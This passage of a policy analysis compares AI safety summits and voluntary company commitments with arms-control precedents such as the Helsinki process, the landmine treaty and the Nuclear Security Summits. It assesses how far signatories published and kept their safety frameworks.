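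This case is the most encouraging on the second question because weak checks became stronger. But the process began with a binding treaty and an existing agency, and governments extended the agency's powers only in response to the discoveries of 1991. That supports Singapore's proposal for a framework convention on AI more than it supports another declaration.

Several writers have proposed an AI agency on this model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that the agency could grow out of the AI safety institutes and the summits, first testing models and later monitoring compliance. Under his plan, only states with certified rules could import the most advanced chips. This copies the nuclear bargain, in which countries accept inspectors and get help with peaceful nuclear technology. He also points out that many steps in making AI chips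 depend on only one to three companies, while each of the controlled nuclear goods has between six and 59 manufacturers. His plan assumes that AI progress will continue to depend mainly on more computing power, and he admits that better algorithms would make the plan less useful.

An international AI inspection agency could repeat the mistake nuclear inspectors made at Tuwaitha in Iraq. If governments decided which data centres it could see, it might confirm every year that those sites were in order while developers trained a prohibited model elsewhere. It would need the right to look for undeclared sites from the beginning, and few governments would grant that before a scandal. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty cannot fill this role either. Its 2026 review conference ended without an agreed final document, and Shaw and colleagues report that negotiators had removed every reference to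 AI from the draft.

### The Helsinki Final Act

In May 1969 Finland offered to host a conference on European security, which the Soviet Union had wanted for years, and invited the United States and Canada as well as European governments. The Finns hoped to strengthen their position as a neutral country between the blocs. Diplomats began preparatory talks outside Helsinki in 1972 and did most of the drafting in Geneva. Leaders of 35 states signed the Final Act in Helsinki on 1 August 1975.

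The Helsinki Final Act is expressly political and could not be registered as a treaty. Moscow got a promise to respect Europe's existing borders, and Western governments got promises on human rights. A less famous part dealt with military exercises, which could look like preparations for an invasion. States agreed to give one another at least 21 days' notice of any manoeuvre with more than 25,000 troops. They could choose to invite foreign observers, but nobody had a right to inspect.

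Governments generally gave notice of their large exercises, with some evasion. When the Soviet Union held Zapad-81 with about 100,000 troops, American officials complained that the notice omitted basic details such as the number taking part. They could complain because the text contained a number, which the American-Chinese incident channel does not have.

States agreed to inspections eleven years after Helsinki, at a follow-up conference in Stockholm that opened in January 1984 and adopted its document in September 1986. They had to announce exercises involving 13,000 or more troops, or 300 or more tanks, at least 42 days in advance. A government that doubted another's account could send inspectors. The other government could not refuse and had to let them in within 36 hours, but it did not have to accept more than three inspections a year. American officers carried out the first inspection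 in August 1987 at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. Like the Final Act, the Stockholm document was not legally binding.

A binding treaty followed in November 1990, when the 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. It limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals, and also capped artillery, armoured vehicles, aircraft and attack helicopters. The parties exchanged detailed lists, inspected one another's bases and destroyed more than 50,000 pieces of equipment by the mid-1990s.

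Soviet political change complicates what would otherwise be a strong precedent for AI summits, in which a neutral host and a nonbinding text were followed by inspections and finally a treaty. Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, midway through this sequence. Soviet officials had long treated foreign inspection as a cover for spying, and the Stockholm talks were stalled until August 1986, when the chief of the Soviet general staff came in person to accept inspectors on Soviet soil.

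Another set of talks helps separate the two influences. From 1973 the same alliances negotiated in Vienna over binding limits to cut their troops in central Europe. Despite more than fifteen years of contact between officials, the talks ended without an agreement, largely because the sides could not agree how many Soviet-bloc soldiers there were or how to check. In 1987 Moscow also accepted intrusive inspections in a medium-range missile treaty with Washington that did not come out of the Helsinki process. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* describes a similar pattern in nuclear talks, which were often slow, depended on the general state of relations and sped up as the Cold War ended.

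The change in Soviet policy therefore probably decided whether there would be inspections, while the Helsinki process affected how quickly they came and what form they took. When Gorbachev's views changed, a conference of all 35 states was already in session with draft rules on notice and observation. Starting new negotiations might have taken years, and by the end of 1991 neither the Warsaw Pact nor the Soviet Union existed. In *The Helsinki Effect* (2001), the political scientist Daniel Thomas argues that the process also helped bring about the policy change itself, because dissidents used the Final Act's human rights promises against their governments. That may be partly true, but it would be a poor basis for planning AI talks, since no AI declaration makes comparable promises that Chinese or American citizens could demand their governments keep.

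A host of AI talks could prepare for a later agreement by getting officials to agree on what counts as a serious incident or a large training run. A text would then be ready if Washington or Beijing became more willing, though the host cannot know whether that will happen. Agreements with verification can also collapse after the politics change. Russia suspended its participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

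### The Ottawa landmine treaty

On 5 October 1996 the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference on anti-personnel mines by inviting the delegates back to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a treaty banning the mines. No such treaty existed yet, and he had told hardly any of the governments beforehand. He was using the host's last speech to move the issue out of a forum that had failed, the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Negotiators there needed consensus, and in May 1996 they had agreed on only some restrictions on how armies use mines.

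A group of small and medium-sized states organised the talks on a treaty banning landmines with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of private groups. Austria wrote the draft. At the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997, delegates could adopt the text by a two-thirds vote, so no single government could block it. The United States joined late and asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, but did not get them and did not sign. In December, 122 states signed the treaty.

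The Mine Ban Treaty forbids its parties to use, make, stockpile or trade anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land, with extensions available for clearance. Each party reports on its own progress once a year. The parties can vote to send a fact-finding mission to a state suspected of a violation, but they have preferred to ask questions in private. Researchers linked to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines have done much of the checking, and they publish a yearly survey, *Landmine Monitor*. They have no right to enter any country, but minefields cause casualties, which hospitals, journalists and deminers can often report.

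With this limited verification, the parties have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Legal trade in mines has almost stopped, and the number of countries that make them has fallen from more than 50 to around a dozen. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants of war fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, partly because some wars ended and mine clearance was funded. Casualties later rose to more than 5,700 in 2023, mainly because of wars in Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine. Few governments seem to have laid new mines while they were parties to the treaty.

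The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan are among the powers that stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits antipersonnel mines. Russia has laid mines over large areas of Ukraine since 2022. The United States has rarely used antipersonnel mines since 1991, which suggests that the stigma had some effect on states outside the treaty. But in 2024 it agreed to send some to Ukraine, which was a party. A year later Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not allow suspension.

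Russia's neighbours Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. They gave the required six months' notice and said openly that they might need mines against a Russian attack. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012. The five countries left because Russia, the most dangerous state in the region, had never joined the treaty. Nobody had accused them of cheating, so an inspectorate would not have kept them in.

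Norway and Finland could try the same approach with their call for control of frontier AI, writing a treaty with willing states instead of waiting for the United States and China, and letting campaigners shame the rest. How well that would work depends on the obligation. A country that clears its own minefields protects its people whatever Russia does, and a country that tests the AI models sold within its borders gets some of the same benefit. A ban on dangerous training runs would have to include the countries whose developers could carry them out.

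### New START and its expiry

An agreement with strong verification can still break down. The New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 700 deployed launchers and 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. The two governments inspected each other's bases and regularly exchanged data. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and did not resume. In 2023, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine and ended the exchange of data.

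For its last three years, the treaty was close to an unverified promise. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that the State Department nevertheless saw no large-scale Russian activity above the limits. Using satellites and other remote means, the department judged that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for parts of 2024. Russia's restraint had various causes, probably including more than a decade of planning its forces around the limits.

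The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without a legal cap on these weapons for the first time since 1972. Putin had offered to keep to the limits informally for another year, without verification. Trump said this sounded like a good idea but sent no formal reply, according to Liang. Six days after the treaty expired, Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would observe the limits as long as the United States did. The United States said it wanted a better treaty that also covered Russia's tactical weapons and dealt with China's growing arsenal, but China refused to take part.

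The Federation of American Scientists estimated that both countries' deployed forces could nearly double if they loaded as many warheads as their missiles, submarines and bombers can carry. It thought so large an increase highly unlikely, and worried more that planners without data would assume the worst about each other.

Since then, diplomacy has mostly produced proposals for talks. In May 2026 the State Department said it had proposed working groups among the five recognised nuclear powers, according to the Congressional Research Service. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that negotiations with the United States should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 19 November Xi hosted Trump and Putin in Shenzhen. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented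 summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control negotiations. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply.

For decades Washington and Moscow tried, with mixed success, to keep nuclear arms control separate from their other disputes. The Federation of American Scientists thinks that period is over, since Russia now wants a general improvement in relations first, and China broke off nuclear talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. The American-Chinese AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, so it isn't shielded from other disputes in this way.

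### How AI compares

Arms controllers have done best with things they can count. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on banning all nuclear tests differed only on the number of inspections a year. The Soviets would accept two or three, and the Americans wanted at least seven. In August they agreed instead to ban tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory. They left out underground tests, which both continued for decades. A similar bargain on AI would cover large training runs at known data centres and leave out what people do with finished models. Shaw and colleagues think much of the danger lies in how models are used, because it depends less on the model than on who uses it, what information it can reach and which decisions it may influence.

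Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, add two problems. Governments built nuclear weapons, while competing companies are building AI and may give national interests less weight. AI may also have changed by the time negotiators finish. Eleven years passed between Helsinki and the Stockholm inspections. At the rate Scher and colleagues use, the computation needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 177,000 in that time. Nobody can be confident the rate will hold that long, but even a small part of that fall would make a fixed limit on training obsolete. Fujimoto and Benz suspect it is too early for AI arms control and see more immediate promise in openness about military research, which is closer to the Helsinki measures than to a treaty.

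Companies will not necessarily oppose such talks. Shaw and colleagues helped to organise a conference in California in April 2026 where people from AI developers met government officials and weapons experts, and they say several leading companies have endorsed continuing the process. The small number of states involved also helps. Two countries have most of the frontier developers, fewer than in any of the older cases except the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. But nobody can work around either country the way Canada worked around holdouts on landmines.

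Governments agree less about the harm from AI than about the harm from biological weapons or landmines. Hardly anyone defends anthrax as a weapon, and landmine victims were easy to photograph. Governments that fear AI also want its benefits, and they disagree about whether the worst danger is an accident, criminal use or a rival government.

| Case | Can outsiders count it? | Who develops it? | Speed of change | Capable states | Agreement on the harm |
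|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | No; a small sample can grow into a stock | Governments, using skills that companies also have | Slow in 1972, much faster now | Dozens | Very wide |
| Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | In principle, but they are small and easy to hide | Governments | Slow | Two made the pledges | Both wanted far fewer |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Declared material, yes; secret plants, with difficulty | Mostly governments | Slow | Nine have the weapons; many more could build them | Wide on new nuclear states, disputed on existing arsenals |
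| Conventional forces in Europe | Yes | Companies build for governments | Slow | 22 parties in 1990 | Both sides feared a surprise attack |
| Landmines | Stocks, yes; laid mines, with difficulty | Companies and state arsenals | Very slow | More than 50 had made them | Wide, except among several military powers |
| Frontier AI | Large data centres, yes; finished models, no | Mostly private companies | Months | Mainly two | Disputed |

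## How the results of such talks are judged

The Soviet Union belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1980s while secretly violating it, so judging the treaty by its membership would have overstated its success. It took nearly two decades and information from a defector to correct that impression. The AI summits are only a few years old, so people who want to know whether they work have to rely on early signs, some of which are much better than others.

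### Five yardsticks

Signatures are the easiest result to count but the least informative. The count also depends on which text is used. At Seoul, nearly three times as many countries signed the ministers' statement as the leaders' declaration, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), while 16 companies signed separate commitments. Nor does a count show who is missing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier developer among the 16, although the organisers had approached others. For companies, the share of leading developers that signed is therefore more useful than the total.

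The precision of the text is a better guide. A reader can measure it by asking of each promise who has to do what, by when, and how an outsider would notice a failure. But a precise promise can still be hardly worth making. A company that promises to publish a document by a certain day, for example, has made a precise promise whatever the document contains.

New bodies cost money and employ people, so governments are less likely to create them just for show. Observers can compare their budgets, staff and legal powers. But an institute can exist without changing what any developer does and, like the British one, may have little to do with the summit credited for it.

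A simple way to judge such talks is to measure the share of promises that signatories have kept by their due dates. The result depends on who supplies the evidence and how the assessor counts partly kept promises. It also doesn't account for how hard the promises were to keep.

The most important question is whether governments and companies behaved differently than they would have without the talks. Nobody can observe this directly, but researchers can look at what the signatories were doing beforehand, compare them with similar companies or countries that did not sign, and check whether action clustered around a deadline. The most common problem with this evidence is that signatories often meant to act anyway.

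### The Nuclear Security Summits

An earlier series of summits shows how these standards apply. Between 2010 and 2016, governments met four times to discuss how to keep terrorists from getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the materials used to make a nuclear bomb. President Barack Obama hosted the first summit in Washington in April 2010, with 47 countries attending. South Korea hosted the second in 2012, the Netherlands hosted the third in 2014, and the last was in Washington in spring 2016. The joint communiqués were non-binding, and they were vague because every participant had to accept them.

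The American organisers got around this by asking each government to bring its own promise, which diplomats called a "house gift". Ukraine, for example, promised in 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium, and the last shipment left in March 2012. From 2012 onwards, groups of countries also made joint promises, called "gift baskets", which other countries were free to ignore. At The Hague, 35 countries agreed to write the International Atomic Energy Agency's security guidelines into their national rules and to invite outside experts to review their arrangements. Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join them at the time.

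Two American organisations, the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, checked each national promise. About 30 countries had made 67 promises in 2010, and shortly before the 2012 summit the two groups judged about 80 per cent of them complete. The White House reported in 2016 that countries had carried out nearly three quarters of the more than 260 promises made at the first three summits. Both figures rest largely on governments' own reports, and holding a training course counted as much as emptying a reactor store.

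The amount of nuclear material removed is a better measure because material can be weighed. According to the White House, by 2016 countries had removed or disposed of more than 3.8 tons of highly enriched uranium and plutonium from over 50 sites in 30 countries. That was about 0.2 per cent of the world's stock, most of which belongs to military programmes that the summits did not cover. But the sites included civilian research reactors that were far less heavily guarded than weapons depots. The Nuclear Threat Initiative counted 32 countries with at least a kilogram of such material in 2012 and 24 in 2016.

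Some of this would have happened without the summits. The United States had run a programme to collect such material since 2004, and Chile's last shipment left weeks before the first summit began. The summits probably sped up the work, since leaders wanted something to announce. In 2014 Japan promised to send away more than 500 kilograms of uranium and plutonium from one research site, and it had done so by the 2016 summit.

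Russia announced in autumn 2014 that it would not attend the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit. It has the world's largest stock of highly enriched uranium, and that winter it also ended most of its joint work with the United States on guarding Russian nuclear sites. The 2016 summit still had 52 participating countries, compared with 53 at the previous one, so a count of participants would barely have reflected the loss of Russia.

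Some results outlasted the series. Five weeks after the final summit, a binding amendment to the main treaty on protecting nuclear material took effect. Governments had adopted it in 2005, and the summit hosts had pressed them to ratify it. A contact group of officials still meets, several countries run training centres they promised, and the International Atomic Energy Agency holds a ministerial conference every few years. But without leaders and their deadlines, progress slowed. The number of countries with bomb material reached 22 in 2018 and was still 22 in 2023, and the agency's 2024 conference ended without an agreed declaration.

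### What companies promised at Seoul

Among the AI texts, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 come closest to a house gift, because each signatory had to produce something of its own by a set date. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The first 16 signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Four more (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA) joined later. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), dates the last additions to 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

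Each company made eight promises:

| Number | What the company undertook to do |
|---|---|
| I | Assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
| II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and monitor how close its models come to them |
| III | Explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds, including by protecting unreleased model weights |
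| IV | Say what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or release the model at all |
| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all this |
| VI | Assign staff, responsibilities and resources to the work |
| VII | Report publicly on how it carries out the promises, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information |
| VIII | Explain whether and how outsiders help to assess its risks and its compliance |

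The only promise with a deadline was to publish a safety framework, a document on how the company would handle severe risks, before the Paris summit. The companies also affirmed a list of good practices, such as sharing information and letting outsiders report flaws. That list closely follows the promises American companies made to the White House in 2023, which nine of the 16 companies had also signed.

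In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026, first released in November 2025), Zhang, Kodama and colleagues found that 12 of the 20 signatories, or 60 per cent, had published a framework. The eight that had not included all three Chinese signatories. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, also has 12 companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. An earlier copy had 11, without NVIDIA and with only a draft from xAI.

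The eight missing companies were 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing rules, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on phones and other devices. A generous count that included both would give 14 of 20, or 70 per cent. Excluding both and counting only the first 16 signatories would give ten of 16, or about 63 per cent. Some of the missing companies could also argue that the commitments did not apply to them, because they cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

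The latest firm count, from December 2025, is 12 of 20, and the total seems to have stopped growing. Zhang and colleagues still reported eight missing companies when they presented their paper in June 2026. A month later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers, giving Mistral an F for its safety framework and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, a D-. These grades fit the older count but do not confirm it, because DeepSeek, which never signed, also got an F, and xAI got a D despite having published a framework.

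### From a published framework to a kept threshold

A company can publish a framework and still leave out what it promised to put in. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), in its version of December 2025, lists which of the 12 frameworks contain which elements. Comparing those lists with the 20 signatures gives a less flattering record than the count of documents:

| Test | Companies that pass | Share of signatories |
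|---|---|---|
| Signed the Seoul commitments | 20 | 100% |
| Published a safety framework | 12 | 60% |
| Set thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 | 45% |
| Also state when they would halt both release and development | 6 | 30% |

The six were Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. To keep to a threshold, they would also have to test each model honestly enough to notice if it crossed that threshold, apply the safeguards they had named, and hold the model back if the safeguards failed. Outsiders see the document but usually not these later steps. There are exceptions, such as in May 2025, when Anthropic switched on stronger protection for a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had reached one of its thresholds. Even then, the company ran the process and judged the result.

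Many frameworks are also too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has followed them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. Companies wrote that they "may consider" pausing, or would do so "as appropriate", and often did not say who would decide. All 12 scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. A company that matched the best of its rivals on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the low scores are not only the result of a harsh comparison between a young industry and aviation. The scores cover only what companies wrote, and do not measure whether they behave better or worse than their frameworks.

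Companies can also change the threshold. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. METR's *Published company policies* lists three revisions up to May 2025 and five more from February 2026 onwards. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause developing a model if its safety measures were inadequate. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company cited collective action problems, the reasoning of the prisoner's dilemma. METR's policy director took the change as more evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks, and feared a "frog-boiling effect" in which danger rises gradually without crossing a clear line.

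It is hard to say whether Anthropic broke its promise. At Seoul it committed not to develop a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. But the signatories also agreed that their approaches might evolve, provided they explained the changes publicly, and Anthropic gave its reasons. It remains one of the 12 because it still has a published framework, so the count does not reflect the weakening of the most important promise.

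*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier pledges to pause near a danger threshold. These are four of the six companies in the last row of the table. The institute has long campaigned for strong action against extreme AI risks, and the reviewers, who include Stuart Russell, share many of its concerns. Mistral complained that their method penalised companies that let customers download and control the models. The grades therefore reflect one school of thought, but anyone can check a claim about a deleted pledge by comparing the old and new documents.

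### The White House commitments

The most thorough study of AI promises covers an earlier set, the eight voluntary commitments that 15 companies made to the White House in 2023. Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find weaknesses, share information about risks, protect model weights, mark AI-generated media and publish reports. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether they kept these promises.

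Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used the wording of the eight promises to write 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, using material the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or about 76 per cent, and the whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vagueness of the promises, as nobody had said, for instance, what a company must do to "protect children".

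The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 tests, more than any other company, and Apple met four, though it had signed a year later than the first group. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that followed in September averaged 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business already fitted the promises better. If so, the difference reflects which companies signed first more than any effect of signing.

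The companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The researchers give an average of 17 per cent in their summary but 22.9 per cent in their results, and only the lower figure can be right. None of the other five companies passed more than two of the three tests, so all 16 together could have earned at most ten of the 48 possible points, or 20.8 per cent.

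Since the researchers used only public evidence, a zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. The companies had promised to publish information in only one commitment, and a firm may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. Scores can also be too high. Meta earned the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. Most companies got full scores for marking AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. The average of 53 per cent is best read as the share of promises for which the public has some evidence, and the true rate of compliance could be higher or lower.

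Wang and colleagues suggest an improvement that would take little effort. Six months after signing, each company would publish a report on what it had done for each promise and whether it had changed anything as a result. The second part would address the hardest criterion, although each company would have a strong incentive to make itself look good.

### When everyone complies

Even if better evidence showed that every company had kept every promise, that would not prove that the promises had done any good. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom explained why in their 1996 paper *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They were answering legal scholars, notably Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who had observed that states keep most of their treaty obligations without much threat of punishment. These scholars attributed most breaches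 to unclear wording, a lack of money or expertise, and the time it takes to change policy, and so argued that help and discussion work better than sanctions.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted that compliance was high but doubted the explanation. Governments choose their agreements, and may mostly choose ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. Downs and his colleagues called the size of the required change the depth of cooperation. The deeper an agreement is, the more a party gains by breaking it while the others comply, and the greater the penalty needed to sustain it. So a record of perfect compliance without penalties may simply show that the agreements were shallow.

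Two hypothetical pledges, each signed by ten AI companies, show the difference. The first is to publish a list of what each new model can do, and the second is to delay a release until an independent tester approves it.

| | Publish a list of abilities | Wait for a tester's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Would have done it anyway | 9 | 0 |
| Did it after signing | 10 | 4 |
| Compliance | 100% | 40% |
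| Companies that changed their behaviour | 1 | 4 |

The pledge with the worse record had four times the effect, and it is also the one that needs enforcement. The rule from the example of the racing states shows how large the penalty must be. If a company saves 0.1 points by not publishing its list and has an even chance of getting caught, a penalty of 0.2 points is enough, and embarrassment in the press might supply it. If the company gains 3 points by releasing its model months early, at the same odds, the penalty has to be 6 points.

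The White House results fit this pattern. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which customers want to know in any case. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the test for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did through agreements with the American AI safety institute. The study does not show what each company would have done without the promises, so it cannot establish how much the promises changed companies' behavior. Even so, averaging the two tests into one score obscures the most important difference in the results.

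The older view still explains part of the Seoul record. The Technology Innovation Institute or Inflection may lack the staff to write a serious framework, and a host could give them a model text, such as the examples METR offers. Mistral and Zhipu have less of an excuse. The argument about depth also has a limit, because an easy promise can lead to a harder one. Once a company has published a threshold, its staff, customers and critics can cite it if the company later falls short. Anthropic received some bad publicity for dropping its pause pledge, which a company that had never made such a pledge would have avoided.

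### The AI summits by all five yardsticks

| Meeting | Signatures | Precision | Bodies created | Promises kept | Changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 states and the EU, with the US and China | Low | International AI Safety Report; the British institute was already under way | Report delivered; early access to models only partly public | Scientific review came earlier |
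| Seoul, 2024 | 10 or 27 states and the EU; 16 companies, later 20 | Fairly high for companies, on one document and one date | Network of institutes | 12 of 20 companies; states' plan for thresholds lapsed | Several frameworks probably came earlier |
| Paris, 2025 | 61 states, without the US and the UK | Low | Current AI, a fund for public-interest AI; nothing to check safety | Little on safety that anyone could check | No clear effect on safety |
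| New Delhi, 2026 | 86 states, with the US and China | Low | No body to check the promises | Too early | Too early |
| Paris Call, 2026 | 6 states at first, later 17 or 18; 10 or 11 developers | Medium; several definite actions but no dates | None yet; a public repository of test results promised | Too early | Too early |
| Bridgetown, 2026 | None sought | Low, apart from a one-year target for a framework | None | Too early | Too early |

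The New Delhi talks have the most signatures, but Seoul has the best record on the harder tests, which is some evidence that counting signatures is misleading. The states at Seoul did worse than the companies. Each company had promised a document it could write alone, whereas the states needed one another and a new host to agree on thresholds.

Observers can judge the Paris Call by its own text. They can check whether a public repository contains test results and whether each signatory government has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. ABC Color reported that politicians also promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, and lawyers in each country can say whether they have done so. But there is no timetable, so nobody can say that a signatory is late.

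The hosts' appeal at Bridgetown can be judged by whether governments have begun serious talks on António Guterres's framework by November 2027. The appeal has no signatories, so governments that miss the date will not have broken a promise. A published list of any pledges participants made, with names and dates, would let others repeat the check that the two American groups carried out before the 2012 nuclear summit.

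### Hosts, companies, laws and incidents

Companies created safety frameworks before any host asked for them. Ritchie and colleagues note that the Seoul commitments drew on the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the hosts cannot take credit for those three. The other nine came after the summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just before or as the Paris summit opened, and xAI released its draft in the same period. This timing is unlikely to be a coincidence, and it is the best evidence that the Seoul hosts changed when companies acted. It does not show whether companies changed what they did with their models, since a company can write a document to meet a deadline without altering its plans.

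The hosts appear to deserve less credit when signatories are compared with companies that never signed. In the July 2026 index, Alibaba, which had not signed the Seoul commitments, got the same D- for its safety framework as Zhipu, which had. DeepSeek, which had not signed either, got the same F as Mistral, which had. This comparison covers only four companies, and most Chinese developers had made promises elsewhere. Seventeen of them, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed separate safety commitments under a Chinese industry alliance in December 2024. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey that found published risk-test results for only three of 13 Chinese developers.

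Laws have since made it harder to measure the effect of the voluntary promise. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice have to give one to the Commission's AI Office. If a large American developer publishes a new framework now, it may be doing so only because it has to. If Mistral finally publishes one, the EU code will probably have had more to do with it than the promise made in Seoul.

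Legislators also took up a practice that companies had started and the summit had spread. This is the clearest case so far of a voluntary AI promise becoming a legal duty, which is the kind of evidence that defenders of the talks need. The summit may not have been necessary, however, since California legislators could have copied three local companies without it. The California law also lets a developer rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification, so the law would not by itself have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge.

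The main rival explanation for the results of 2026 is that incidents, rather than the talks, caused them. The hacking incidents that Gill gave as the reason for the Bridgetown summit also preceded the Paris Call. Incidents frighten all developers, whether or not they have signed anything, so comparing signatories with non-signatories can help separate the two explanations. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call, while Google and Meta did not. If all four give independent testers much the same access by the end of 2027, fear of another attack or pressure from regulators will be the likelier cause. If only the two signatories give that access, the French hosts will have a better claim to some of the credit, unless those companies had already planned to give it.
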